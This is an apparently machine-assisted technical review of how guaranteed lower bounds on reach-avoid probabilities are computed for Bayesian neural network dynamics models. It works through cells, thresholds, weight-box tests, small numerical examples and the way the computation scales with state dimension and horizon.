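# Scaling certified reach-avoid probabilities for Bayesian neural network dynamics to more state dimensions and longer horizons

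## The reach-avoid probability of a BNN model and its certified lower bound

A controlled system, such as a car, drone or robot arm, satisfies a reach-avoid property if it enters a goal region within a fixed time without touching an unsafe region on the way. Most real systems move with some randomness, so engineers work with the reach-avoid probability, which is the chance that a run from a given starting state succeeds. Algorithms that check more complex requirements over time also compute this probability as an intermediate step.

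Computing the reach-avoid probability requires a model of how the system moves. When no reliable equations are available, one can fit a neural network to recorded triples of state, action and next state. An ordinary network returns a single prediction for each input, with no indication of how many similar examples were in its training data. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. Training updates a prior distribution on the data by Bayes' rule to give the posterior. Networks drawn from the posterior tend to make similar predictions where data were plentiful and different ones where data were scarce, so the spread of their predictions is a rough measure of the model's uncertainty from limited data. Practitioners cannot compute the posterior of a realistic network exactly, so they approximate it, often with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo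 (HMC), which produces a list of sampled weight vectors, or with variational inference (VI), which fits a Gaussian distribution over the weights.

*Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for computing guaranteed lower bounds on reach-avoid probabilities for such models. The same six authors extended it in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023; final version in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). This section describes the method in detail because proposals for larger systems and longer horizons are easiest to follow as changes to it.

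### The model and its value function

The model is a random process in discrete time:

$$x_k = f^{w}(x_{k-1}, u_{k-1}) + v_k, \qquad u_k = \pi_k(x_k).$$

The state after $k$ steps is $x_k$, a vector of $n$ numbers. For a puck sliding on a plane, $n = 4$, with two positions and two velocities. The action is $u_k$, and the policy $\pi_k$ is the fixed rule that turns a state into an action, either a look-up table or a second, ordinary neural network. The function $f^w$ is the network with weights $w$, drawn at random from the posterior. The noise $v_k$ is Gaussian with mean zero and independent coordinates, each with variance $\sigma^2$. The construction assumes that the model redraws $w$ at every step, whereas some other learned models, such as the one in *Distributional Gradient Matching for Learning Uncertain Neural Dynamics Models* (2021), draw their random element once and keep it for the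 whole trajectory.

The specification consists of a goal set $G$, a safe set $S$ that does not overlap with $G$, and a horizon $N$, the number of steps allowed. Every state outside both sets is unsafe. A run succeeds if it reaches $G$ at some step $k \le N$ and is in $S$ at every earlier step, regardless of what happens afterward.

Instead of adding up the probabilities of all successful runs, one can work backwards from the last step. Let $V_k(x)$, the value function, be the probability of success for a system that is in state $x$ at time $k$. Then

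$$V_N(x) = \mathbf{1}_G(x), \qquad V_k(x) = \mathbf{1}_G(x) + \mathbf{1}_S(x)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_{k+1}(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k = x\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_G(x)$ is 1 if $x$ lies in $G$ and 0 otherwise, and likewise for $S$. At the last step only the states already in the goal succeed. At any earlier step a goal state has value 1, an unsafe state has value 0, and a safe state has the average value of wherever the system goes next. Wicker and colleagues prove by induction that $V_0(x)$ equals the reach-avoid probability from $x$.

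The trouble is the average. Written out, it is a double integral:

$$\int \left[ \int V_{k+1}\big(f^w(x, \pi_k(x)) + v\big)\, \mathcal{N}(v \mid 0, \sigma^2 I)\, dv \right] p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw,$$

with $p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$ the posterior given the training data $\mathcal{D}$. The outer integral runs over every weight in the network. Even the small network that Wicker and colleagues use for the puck, with six inputs, one hidden layer of 50 units and four outputs, has 554 weights and biases, and these act on the output through nonlinear activation functions, so the integral has no closed form. One step before the end, $V_{k+1}$ is at least a simple function, 1 on the goal and 0 elsewhere. One step earlier it is itself the result of an integral that nobody can solve, and the recursion needs its value at every point of a continuous space.

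Methods therefore compute a lower bound instead. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a reach-avoid probability certificate as any bounded function that never exceeds the exact reach-avoid probability. Even the function that is zero everywhere meets this definition, so finding a valid certificate is easy, and the difficulty is in making the bound large enough to be useful.

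### Cells, thresholds and weight sets

The method first divides $S \cup G$ into finitely many cells, whose number grows exponentially with $n$. For each cell $q$ and time step $k$, it needs a lower bound $K_k(q)$ on $V_k(x)$ that holds for every state $x$ in $q$. At the last step, $K_N(q) = 1$ if $q$ lies inside the goal and 0 otherwise. The remaining task is to compute $K_k$ from $K_{k+1}$.

Let $q$ be a cell in the safe set, and suppose the table $K_{k+1}$ is complete. Two kinds of randomness affect the next state reached from $q$.

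Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no bounded region is certain to contain the next state. The method therefore fixes a probability $\eta$ and considers only noise values between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ in each coordinate, where $\epsilon = \sqrt{2\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{erf}^{-1}(\eta)$ is chosen so that a coordinate falls in this range with probability $\eta$. Wicker and colleagues use $\eta = 0.99$, which makes $\epsilon$ about 2.58 standard deviations. All $n$ coordinates fall in range with probability $\eta^n$, and the bound treats every other outcome as a failure.

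Then the weights. For a given $w$, the states in $q$ and the allowed noise values lead to a whole region of possible next states, which may cover several cells with different entries in $K_{k+1}$. To keep track of this, the method divides the probability scale into bands with thresholds $0 = v_0 \le v_1 \le \dots \le v_{n_p} = 1$. The weight set $H_i$ (the full notation also carries the cell, the time and the policy) contains every $w$ for which all states in $q$, under all allowed noise values, move to cells whose $K_{k+1}$ lies between $v_{i-1}$ and $v_i$. The one-step bound for band $i$ is

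$$R_i(q, k) = \eta^n \int_{H_i} p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw,$$

that is, the noise factor times the posterior mass of the weight set. It is a lower bound on the probability of moving in one step from any state in $q$ to cells in band $i$. A run that lands in band $i$ succeeds with probability at least $v_{i-1}$, the band's lower edge, so for a cell in $S$

$$K_k(q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n_p} v_{i-1}\, R_i(q, k),$$

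and $K_k(q) = 1$ for a cell in the goal. The lowest band has lower edge zero and adds nothing.

The proof that $K_k(q) \le V_k(x)$ for every $x$ in $q$ is by induction backward from the last step. Since $V_{k+1}$ is never negative, dropping the noise values beyond $\epsilon$ and the weights that belong to no weight set can only lower the exact double integral. Replacing $V_{k+1}$ by its smallest value over the remaining noise values can also only lower it. By the induction hypothesis, $V_{k+1}$ is at least $K_{k+1}$, which is at least $v_{i-1}$ on $H_i$. The theorem's one condition is that the weight sets must not overlap, because the sum would then count some posterior mass twice. This condition can always be met by assigning any overlap to one of the sets.

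### Finding weights that provably work

Nobody can write down $H_i$ exactly for a neural network, but any subset of it still gives a lower bound, though a smaller one. In *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) find such subsets for a single prediction. Given a set of inputs, they bound from below the posterior probability that the network maps all of them into one output region. The reach-avoid method reuses their technique at every step and for every cell. In *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) point out that this search through weight space distinguishes verifying BNNs from verifying ordinary networks, and they propose two algorithms for tighter bounds on the single-prediction problem.

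The technique tests boxes of weights. To build each box, it draws one weight vector from the posterior and lets each entry vary by up to $\rho_w$ in either direction. It then runs interval bound propagation, which does arithmetic on ranges instead of single numbers. If a weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and its input between 1 and 2, their product lies between 0.4 and 1.2. Sums of ranges work the same way, and an increasing activation function maps the ends of a range to the ends of the new range. The inputs to the first layer are the ranges of the state coordinates over the cell and a range for the action. If the policy is a look-up table, the action is constant on the cell; if it is a neural network, a first pass of the same arithmetic through that network gives the action range. Widening the final output by $\epsilon$ on each side gives the successor box, which contains the next state for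 every state in the cell, every weight vector in the weight box and every allowed noise value. The successor box usually also contains states that cannot be reached, because the arithmetic treats quantities computed from the same state as if they varied independently.

With these parts the journal version's Algorithm 1 fits in a few lines. It uses a single movable threshold $v$, so two bands. For each time step $k$, from $N-1$ down to 0 (the printed loop counts from $N$ to 1, although its body computes $K_k$ from $K_{k+1}$), and for each cell $q$ outside the goal:

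1. Set $v$ to the largest value of $K_{k+1}$ in a neighbourhood of $q$.
2. Draw a weight vector from the posterior and widen it into a weight box.
3. Compute the successor box.
4. Keep the weight box if every cell that the successor box touches has $K_{k+1} \ge v$. States outside $S \cup G$ count as zero.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the chosen number of samples, trim the kept boxes so that none overlap, add up their posterior mass, and set $K_k(q) = v \cdot \eta^n \cdot \text{mass}$.

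The rule for $v$ in step 1 is a heuristic, and any other choice would also give a valid bound. Raising the threshold multiplies the mass by a larger number but admits fewer boxes. The random draws also affect only the bound's tightness, not its validity. If the posterior is a Gaussian from variational inference, the mass of a box can be computed from the error function without sampling, and the draws only determine where the algorithm searches. For other posteriors, Wicker and colleagues mention Monte Carlo or numerical integration, which introduces its own error. With HMC, the posterior is a finite list of samples, and the mass is the share of them that pass the test.

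Computing $K_k$ requires $K_{k+1}$ but no values from later time steps. Any loss in the bound at step $k+1$ therefore carries over to step $k$, and the rest of the computation cannot recover it. Losses propagate backwards in time, from the end of the horizon to the start, where the answer is read off.

### A small example by hand

This example uses a system with one state variable, which is safe between 0 and 4 and unsafe elsewhere. Four cells of width 1, $q_1$ to $q_4$, cover the safe range, and the goal is $q_4$, between 3 and 4. The horizon is $N = 2$, the noise level is $\eta = 0.99$, and the policy is the same at both steps. The posterior masses in the table are invented. In practice they would come from testing weight boxes.

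| Cell | Mass with successor box inside $q_4$ (invented) | Inside $q_3 \cup q_4$ (invented) | Inside $q_2 \cup q_3 \cup q_4$ (invented) | $K_2$ | $K_1$ | $K_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $q_2$ | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.750 |
| $q_3$ | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| $q_4$ (goal) | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Let the neighbourhood in step 1 of the algorithm reach one cell to each side. At $k = 1$ the neighbourhood of $q_3$ includes the goal, so $v = 1$ and only weight boxes whose successor box lies wholly in $q_4$ count. Therefore $K_1(q_3) = 1 \times 0.99 \times 0.90 = 0.891$. The neighbourhood of $q_2$ contains only cells with $K_2 = 0$, so the threshold and the bound for $q_2$ are both zero.

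At $k = 0$, the best neighbour of $q_2$ is $q_3$, with a value of 0.891. We now count the boxes whose successor boxes lie inside $q_3 \cup q_4$, which gives $K_0(q_2) = 0.891 \times 0.99 \times 0.85 \approx 0.750$. From any state between 1 and 2, the model therefore reaches the goal safely within two steps with probability at least about 0.75.

Suppose the sampler had, by chance, found a mass of only 0.80 for $q_3$ at $k = 1$. Then $K_1(q_3)$ would drop to 0.792 and $K_0(q_2)$ to 0.666, although nothing about $q_2$ has changed.

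The bound also depends on the choice of thresholds. The zero for $q_1$ results from the heuristic used to choose them. If the algorithm had used $v = 1$ for $q_2$ at the first stage, it would have found $K_1(q_2) = 0.99 \times 0.30 = 0.297$, and then $K_0(q_1) = 0.297 \times 0.99 \times 0.95 = 0.279$. Adding bands can also raise the bound. With one threshold, $q_3$ gains nothing from having two steps available. A further band for the weights that keep the system inside $q_3 \cup q_4$ without carrying all of $q_3$ into the goal (mass $0.98 - 0.90 = 0.08$) includes the chance of reaching the goal on the second step, which raises $K_0(q_3)$ to $0.99 \times (0.90 + 0.08 \times 0.891) = 0.962$.

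### What the certificate covers

The theorem guarantees that, from every state in cell $q$, the model run under the given policy satisfies the given specification with probability at least $K_0(q)$. A new policy, goal or obstacle requires a new computation. A more serious limitation is that the probability is defined for the learned model and its approximate posterior, so the guarantee does not cover the physical system.

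In the supplement to their 2021 paper, Wicker and colleagues warn that if the posterior is flawed, for instance because the inference method is too crude, the certified probabilities may not match the true ones. Their later experiments illustrate this. On one obstacle course for the puck, they trained the dynamics model once with HMC and once with variational inference (VI), and certified a learned policy in each case. The average lower bound over the state space was 0.212 with HMC and 0.399 with VI. The course and the puck's physics were the same, but the model's uncertainty was 5 to 10 times lower under VI, which is known to understate uncertainty. So the method that probably estimated the model's uncertainty less accurately produced the higher bound. A high $K_0$ is only as reliable as the posterior used to compute it, and comparing certified bounds across models trained in different ways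 can be badly misleading.

Even when the model is accurate, a low bound is not evidence of danger. In the 2021 obstacle task, the region directly behind the obstacle received a bound of exactly 0, although simulated runs got around the obstacle and reached the goal. Wicker and colleagues also compared bounds with success rates over 100 simulated runs of the model itself. For policies learned without regard to the bound, the puck succeeded in 73.8% of runs against a certified average of 0.444, a three-variable car model in all runs against 0.786, and a hovercraft in all runs against 0.668. Both numbers in each pair describe the same model, so errors in the learned dynamics cannot explain the difference. The statistical error from using 100 runs is also far too small to explain gaps of 0.2 to 0.3, so most of the difference is success probability that the computation failed to certify.

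## How the number of cells grows with state dimension, and what has been certified

The algorithm computes a separate bound for every cell at every time step, so its running time depends mainly on the number of cells. Cutting each of the $n$ state axes into $m$ equal pieces gives $m^n$ cells, and a horizon of $N$ steps then takes

$$N \cdot m^n$$

one-step bounds. Doubling the horizon doubles the work, while adding one state variable multiplies it by $m$. With ten pieces per axis, a car model with three variables has 1,000 cells and a puck model with four has 10,000. Drone models usually have twelve variables (position, orientation and the rate of change of each), which would mean a trillion cells.

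Each one-step bound takes little computation by comparison. Wicker and colleagues estimate that passing one weight box through the network by interval bound propagation takes about as much computation as four ordinary evaluations of the network. The algorithm repeats this for every weight box it draws, so the computation for one bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights and the number of draws. Tighter ways of enclosing the network's outputs exist, but the one Wicker and colleagues discuss, proposed by Leonard Berrada and colleagues in 2021, takes time exponential in the number of state variables for each bound. With that method, both the number of cells and the time for each bound would grow exponentially with state dimension.

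When the algorithm also has to choose the policy, it divides each of the $c$ control axes into $t$ settings and tries every combination in every cell, which takes $t^c \cdot N \cdot m^n$ evaluations. For the puck, Wicker and colleagues try 100 force vectors per cell, equivalent to ten settings on each of two axes. Four controls with ten settings each would mean 10,000 combinations per cell.

In the published timings, however, certifying a given policy took six hours and choosing one took eight, far from a hundredfold difference. Wicker and colleagues do not explain why the gap is so small. One plausible reason is that the search scores each action with a simpler calculation, the average over 250 posterior draws of the smallest value in the successor box, and does not collect and trim weight boxes for every action it tries. If the search accounts for the two extra hours, searching 10,000 combinations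 would take about 200 hours on the same grid.

This growth also occurs in systems other than Bayesian networks. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026), a survey of verification methods that work from data, reports that when a continuous system is divided into finitely many regions, the computation typically grows exponentially with both the state and the input dimension.

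### Why coarser cells are not a free escape

The obvious way to reduce computation is to use fewer, larger cells. If the total number of cells is fixed, the number of pieces per axis, $m$, is the $n$-th root of that total, so it shrinks quickly as the state dimension $n$ grows. With 30,625 cells, $m$ is about 13 for four variables, between five and six for six variables, less than four for eight, and barely more than two for twelve.

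Larger cells weaken the bound in two ways. A wider cell generally has a wider successor box, which is less likely to pass the threshold test. Also, if a successor box touches even the edge of a cell, the calculation uses the value for that whole cell, which is a worst case over all the states in it.

The four-cell example from the previous section shows how much merging cells can weaken the bound. If $q_2$ and $q_3$ become one cell from 1 to 3, a weight vector counts toward reaching the goal in one step only if it carries every state between 1 and 3 into $q_4$. The mass of such weights is at most 0.30, the smaller of the two old masses. With a single threshold of 1, the bound for the merged cell is at most $0.99 \times 0.30 = 0.297$ at both $k = 1$ and $k = 0$. Adding a band for weights that keep the system inside the merged cell or the goal raises the bound at $k = 0$ to at most $0.99 \times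 (0.30 + 0.65 \times 0.297) \approx 0.49$. The two separate cells had bounds of 0.750 and 0.891.

The puck shows the same effect with published numbers. With Wicker and colleagues' constants, one step takes the position $p$ along an axis to $p + 0.35s$ and the velocity $s$ to $0.93s + 0.07u$, where $u$ is the force along that axis, between $-1$ and 1. Their cells are 0.02 wide in position and 0.08 wide in velocity. Even if a network has learned these equations perfectly, with no noise and no spread in its weights, the next positions from a single cell span $0.02 + 0.35 \times 0.08 = 0.048$ along each axis, or 2.4 position cells. The successor box touches three or four cells along each position axis and usually two along each velocity axis, so up to 64 cells. With a third spatial axis the maximum is 512, so finding the worst value among them also takes longer as the dimension rises.

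More than half of that width in position comes from the velocity cell. Doubling the width of the velocity cells would cut the number of cells in the puck's grid by a factor of four, but it would widen the range of next positions to 0.076, nearly four position cells. Coarser velocity cells would therefore lose some of the precision gained from fine position cells.

A cell that is too wide gets a bound of zero. If the successor box of a cell $q$ outside the goal overlaps $q$ for every weight box, then a weight box passes only if the threshold is no higher than the cell's value at the next time step, so $K_k(q) \le K_{k+1}(q)$. Since $K_N(q) = 0$, the bound is zero at every earlier step, however long the horizon. For the bound to be positive, the successor box for some weight boxes must lie entirely outside $q$ along at least one axis after a single step.

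By this arithmetic, a puck near rest fails the test. A velocity cell is 0.08 wide, while the strongest force changes a velocity near zero by only about 0.07 per step, and a puck that barely moves stays in its position cell. A cell that contains zero velocity along both axes would therefore have a bound of zero unless it lies in the goal. Wicker and colleagues do not break their results down by speed, so it is unclear how much this affected their averages. Halving the width of the velocity cells would solve the problem if the noise is small, but would require four times as many cells for motion in a plane and eight times as many for motion in three dimensions. Halving the width on all $n$ axes of the state space multiplies the number of cells by $2^n$, which is 16 for four variables and 256 for eight.

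### What one or two more axes would cost

Wicker and colleagues report running times only in the journal version. Certifying the four-variable puck over 50 steps took about six hours on 90 logical CPU cores. The table of training settings gives a grid of $35 \times 35 \times 5 \times 5 = 30{,}625$ cells for two of the three obstacle courses. If certification used this grid, adding a spatial axis, with its position and velocity, would multiply the number of cells by $35 \times 5 = 175$. The rows below for more than two axes are calculated rather than measured.

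| Spatial axes | State variables | Cells | Time for 50 steps on the same machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 30,625 | 6 hours (measured) |
| 3 | 6 | about 5.4 million | about 44 days |
| 4 | 8 | about 938 million | about 21 years |

The cell count in the first row may not be the number used for certification. The table labels the grid "policy size (discretization of the state-space)", meaning the look-up table that holds the learned policy, and Wicker and colleagues do not separately state how many cells the certification used. Two details suggest a different number. They clip velocities to the range from $-0.5$ to 0.1, and cells 0.08 wide divide that range into 7.5 pieces, not five. Also, the policy grid for the third course, Zigzag, has only $25 \times 25 \times 3 \times 3 = 5{,}625$ cells, less than a fifth as many, yet they report roughly equal running times for all three courses and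 attribute this to the shared state space. With 35 position pieces and eight velocity pieces per axis, the grid would have 78,400 cells, and each extra spatial axis would multiply the running time by 280. Six hours would become 70 days with one more axis and about 54 years with two, so the conclusion is the same with either cell count.

The cells within one time step do not depend on each other, so the work splits easily across machines. Six hours on 90 cores is 540 core-hours. Finishing the four-axis case in the same six hours would take about 2.8 million cores.

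More efficient code may help, but at the resolution of the 30,625-cell grid, each added spatial axis multiplies the running time by 175. The published run works out at 0.5 to 1.3 core-seconds per one-step bound, depending on the cell count. The puck network has 554 weights and biases, and two of the courses use a posterior of 500 samples, so four passes per sample take about a million multiplications. One core should need about a millisecond for that. A more efficient implementation may therefore be several hundred times faster, although looking up values and trimming weight boxes also take time. Even with a thousandfold speedup, three spatial axes would take about an hour, four about a week, and five nearly four years.

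All these estimates are probably too low, because they assume that computing a single bound takes the same amount of work in every dimension. As the dimension grows, the network gets more inputs and outputs, the successor box touches more cells, and the model may need more weight draws.

Time becomes a limit before memory does. The recursion only needs the table for the next time step, which at eight bytes per cell would take about 7.5 gigabytes for four spatial axes and about 1.3 terabytes for five. Methods that also store the probability of moving from each cell to each other cell run out of memory much earlier. *Interval Markov decision processes* (IMDPs) have this problem. They are finite models with actions, and their transition probabilities are known only to lie within intervals. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes a version of IMDPs that needs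 exponentially less storage.

### Published certificates for BNN dynamics

The table below draws on two papers by Wicker and colleagues. Rows marked 2021 come from the conference paper and its supplement, where they use variational inference. Rows marked 2024 come from the journal version, where they mostly use HMC. A dash means that they do not state the figure. Searches of the preprint literature from 2024 to 2026 found no certificate for BNN dynamics newer than the journal version, but may have missed work published only in journals or conference proceedings.

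| Year | System | State variables, controls | Cells | Horizon certified | Property | Hidden layers × units | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Car, Zigzag course | 3, 2 | – | – | reach-avoid | 1 × 64 | – |
| 2021 | Car, harder Zigzag course | 3, 2 | – | – | reach-avoid | 1 × 64 | – |
| 2021 | Puck, open plane | 4, 2 | – | 30 | reach, with a speed limit | 1 × 64 | – |
| 2021 | Puck, one obstacle | 4, 2 | – | – | reach-avoid | 1 × 64 | – |
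| 2021 | Hovercraft | 5, 3 (equations show 4, 3) | – | – | reach-avoid | 1 × 64 | – |
| 2021 | Ball robot | 8, 2 | some variables not divided | – | reach | 1 × 128 | – |
| 2021 | Car robot | 23, 2 | – | 1 | forward invariance | 1 × 128 | – |
| 2024 | Puck, courses V1 and V2 | 4, 2 | 30,625 in the policy grid | 50 | reach-avoid | 1 × 50 | about 6 h on 90 logical cores |
| 2024 | Puck, Zigzag course | 4, 2 | 5,625 in the policy grid | 50 | reach-avoid | 1 × 50 | about 6 h on 90 logical cores |
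| 2024 | Puck, V1, depth test | 4, 2 | half of the V1 state space | – | reach-avoid | 1 to 3 × 12 | more draws for 3 layers: 1.5 times as long |
| 2024 | Puck with more spatial axes | up to 48 in total, perhaps with actions | neighbouring cells only | 1 | forward invariance | up to 1,000 units in the 12-dimensional test | – |

The largest system with a multi-step certificate over a full grid is the hovercraft, which has either four or five state dimensions. The supplement lists five state variables, but its equations of motion have only four (three position coordinates and a heading). All the networks in the multi-step rows are small, with either one hidden layer of at most 128 units or up to three hidden layers of 12 units each.

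The "Time Horizon" column in the 2021 supplement, with values from 3 to 10, gives the length of the action sequences used in the search that produced the policy, not the length of the certificate. That search, a standard method called PE-TS, samples thousands of random action sequences, scores each by its predicted reward, carries out the first action of the best one and repeats. For the puck on the open plane, the column lists 9, while the certificate covers 30 steps. In the journal version, the "Max Horizon" values of 25, 45 and 35 for the three courses are the maximum lengths of the trajectories used to collect training data, whereas the running time above is for 50 certified steps.

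Only two cases from 2021 have a stated horizon (30 steps for the puck on the open plane and one step for the car robot), and none has a cell count or a running time. For most rows, a new method can therefore be compared with the published results only on state dimension, not on horizon or speed.

### The one-step results in 25 and 48 dimensions

The abstract of the 2021 paper mentions problems with more than 10 dimensions, and the introduction mentions a 25-dimensional car, which is a simulated robot with two driven wheels and noisy sensors. The supplement lists 23 state variables and 2 controls, so 25 is the number of network inputs.

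The certified property is also much weaker than reach-avoid. Wicker and colleagues certify one-step forward invariance, which requires that the current action not move the robot away from the goal region at the next step. This property does not involve obstacles, and a robot that stands still satisfies it without ever reaching the goal. They write that they chose it because reach properties would need too many cells for this robot. Splitting each axis into two pieces would already give $2^{23}$, or about 8.4 million, cells, each spanning half the range of every variable. Five pieces per axis would give about $10^{16}$ cells.

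The 48-dimensional result in the journal version has the same limit. Wicker and colleagues generalise the puck from the plane to $n$ spatial axes and count $3n$ continuous values, $n$ each for position, velocity and force. If 48 is this count, the system has 16 spatial axes, 32 state variables and 16 controls, although the wording could also mean 48 state variables. Wicker and colleagues move the goal at every step so that it is always one step ahead on the way to the final target. The horizon is then $N = 1$, and the computation only has to consider the cells that the puck can reach in one step. The bound is about 0.5 at 48 dimensions and falls quickly as the dimension rises.

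In these experiments, the test on weight boxes still gives a positive bound with dozens of inputs, and in a 12-dimensional version it worked for networks of up to 1,000 hidden units. Such bounds also work for Bayesian image classifiers. Batten and colleagues tightened them by up to 40% on benchmarks such as MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. In all these cases the method checks one small region around one input point, which can remain feasible even when the network has many inputs. The computation grows rapidly with dimension when a certificate has to cover the whole state space, because a multi-step bound needs a value for every place where the system might go next.

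Linking one-step certificates into a longer one requires proving, at each step, that the next state lands in a region from which the following step also has a certificate. A high bound at one moving goal does not prove this. Even with such a chain, a probability of 0.5 per link would give a bound of about 0.03 after five steps and less than $10^{-15}$ after 50. Wicker and colleagues conclude that certifying the entire state space is computationally infeasible in more dimensions than their main experiments have.

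### Leaving variables off the grid

The eight-variable ball robot has a multi-step reach property in the table, even though it has twice as many state variables as the puck. Wicker and colleagues managed this by discretising only some of the variables. For both of their high-dimensional robots, they do not discretise those that are "not safety-critical", such as the direction in which the car robot's main sensor points.

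Whether the result is still a valid lower bound depends on how the omitted variables are handled. The network needs a value for every input, and a variable that doesn't define the goal or the safe set can still affect where the robot goes.

Suppose the computation fixes such a variable at a typical value. Here is a small system for which that fails. Let $p$ be a position and $y$ a direction, either 1 or $-1$, with

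$$p_{k+1} = p_k + y_k, \qquad y_{k+1} = -y_k.$$

The robot starts at $p = 0$ with $y = 1$, and the goal is $p = 2$. It moves to 1, turns around, moves back to 0, and repeats this forever, so the reach probability is zero for every horizon. A computation that always sets $y = 1$ moves the robot from 0 to 1 and then from 1 to 2, so it returns a bound of 1 for a horizon of two steps. The first step is correct, but the second uses the table entry for $p = 1$, which holds only for $y = 1$, and the robot arrives there with $y = -1$. The proof by induction requires the entry to hold for every state in the cell.

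The sound alternative is to treat the undivided variable's whole range as a single piece, so that the successor box allows for every possible value. In the example, $y$ ranges from $-1$ to 1, the robot may move either way from every position, and the bound is zero, which is correct. As with any coarse cell, the successor box is wide. If the variable strongly affects the motion, the bound will usually be too low to be useful. The loss may be small when the effect is weak, so this approach is reasonable for something like the direction of a sensor, provided it barely affects the robot's movement.

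The range must also contain the variable at every later step, not just at the start. Otherwise the system can leave the region that the table covers, and the algorithm has to count such exits as failures. Wicker and colleagues may have something like this in mind when they suggest dividing only the safety-critical variables into cells and certifying single-step constraints on the others. To support a multi-step bound, those constraints would have to hold at every step, and the probability of breaking them would have to be subtracted from the final bound.

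Wicker and colleagues do not state which variables they left undivided for the ball robot, or whether the network received a range or a fixed value for them. The certificate is sound if the network received the full range, with a check at each step, but fixed values would limit it to a model in which those variables never change, and the reported probability could be too high. They acknowledge in the same supplement that a formal reach-avoid certificate has to account fully for how the dimensions may depend on each other. It seems safest to count the ball robot as evidence that a partly divided state space can give high probabilities, and to leave it out when asking how many variables a full certificate can handle.

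Control theorists drop variables more carefully by building a model with fewer variables and proving how far its behaviour can differ from the original's. They then divide only the smaller model's state space into cells. Samari and colleagues describe this reduction as a standard first step for high-dimensional systems. For stochastic systems, the bound on the difference holds only with a certain probability, so the final guarantee has to allow for the chance that it fails. Neither paper on BNN dynamics uses this method.

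### Neighbouring work

The table leaves out several results on systems close to BNN dynamics. In 2021 Mathias Lechner and colleagues certified the safety of systems with a Bayesian network as the controller, but they assumed known dynamics without noise. In 2022 Steven Adams and colleagues handled learned dynamics over many steps, but they modeled them with an ordinary network plus Gaussian noise instead of a posterior over weights.

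The most closely related work since 2024 is *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024), which uses deep kernel learning to pass the inputs through a neural network and fit a Gaussian process to the result. The method divides the state space into regions and builds an IMDP whose transition intervals account for modelling error, region size and noise. If the error bounds hold, the true system's transition probabilities lie within these intervals, so the guarantee is stronger than that of the BNN certificates, which hold only for the learned model. But the method still needs a finite set of regions that covers the state space, so the number of regions in a uniform grid still grows as $m^n$.

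*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) instead follows sets of states forward through a learned network and its controller, and demonstrates this on a quadrotor and a robot that pushes a T-shaped block. The network has fixed weights, and the method computes a region that encloses the possible trajectories, not a reach-avoid probability.

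## What the one-step bound loses to noise, weights and network depth

Finer cells raise the bound, but it would stay below the true probability even on an extremely fine grid. With a single threshold, the bound for a cell outside the goal is that threshold times $\eta^n$ times the posterior mass of the accepted weight boxes. The factor $\eta^n$ lowers the bound because the method ignores extreme noise. The mass is usually too small as well, because the method counts only weights inside tested boxes and because interval arithmetic overestimates the spread of the network's outputs.

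### Noise

At $\eta = 0.99$, the factor $\eta^n$ is 0.961 for the puck's four state variables, 0.794 for the car robot's 23 and 0.617 for 48. No cell outside the goal can have a bound above $\eta^n$, even if every network in the posterior maps the whole cell into the goal in one step. In 2021, Wicker and colleagues reported an average bound of 0.971 for the hovercraft under a policy trained to raise the bound. This exceeds the cap for both four state variables (0.961) and five (0.951), so the average probably includes cells inside the goal, where the bound is 1. Otherwise the run must have used a higher $\eta$ than the stated 0.99.

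Noise may also explain much of why the one-step bound is only about 0.5 in the 48-dimensional test. If all 48 dimensions are state variables, noise alone lowers the bound to 0.617, and the other losses contribute a further factor of 0.81. If 16 of the dimensions are forces, leaving 32 state variables, the factors are 0.725 for noise and 0.69 for the other losses.

Raising $\eta$ shrinks this loss but widens the successor box, which extends $\epsilon$ beyond the network's output on each side.

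| $\eta$ | $\epsilon$ in standard deviations | $\eta^4$ | $\eta^{23}$ | $\eta^{48}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.96 | 0.815 | 0.307 | 0.085 |
| 0.99 | 2.58 | 0.961 | 0.794 | 0.617 |
| 0.999 | 3.29 | 0.996 | 0.977 | 0.953 |
| 0.9999 | 3.89 | 0.9996 | 0.998 | 0.995 |

Gaussian tails are so thin that the widening is slow. A Gaussian variable falls more than $t$ standard deviations from its mean with probability at most $e^{-t^2/2}$. To keep the total noise loss over $n$ coordinates below $\delta$, it is therefore enough to set

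$$\epsilon = \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n/\delta)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.01$ this gives 3.5 standard deviations for 4 coordinates, 4.1 for 48 and 4.8 for 1,000.

The wider box matters more when the noise is large relative to the cells. Going from $\eta = 0.99$ to 0.9999 adds about $2.6\sigma$ to the width of the successor box on every axis. The puck's position cells are 0.02 wide, so with $\sigma = 0.001$ the box grows by only about an eighth of a cell, and the change removes nearly all of the noise loss. With $\sigma = 0.02$ the box grows by more than two and a half cells per axis, and many weight boxes that passed the threshold test would fail. The proof works for any $\epsilon$, so one could try several values of $\eta$ for each cell and keep the highest bound.

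A one-step test can avoid part of the loss, because noise in a coordinate needs a limit only if the table $K_{k+1}$ depends on that coordinate. At the last step the table is 1 on the goal and 0 elsewhere, so only the coordinates that define the goal matter. If the goal in the 48-dimensional test restricts only 16 positions, the factor could be $0.99^{16} \approx 0.85$. At earlier steps of a multi-step computation, the table generally depends on every coordinate, so all $n$ factors apply.

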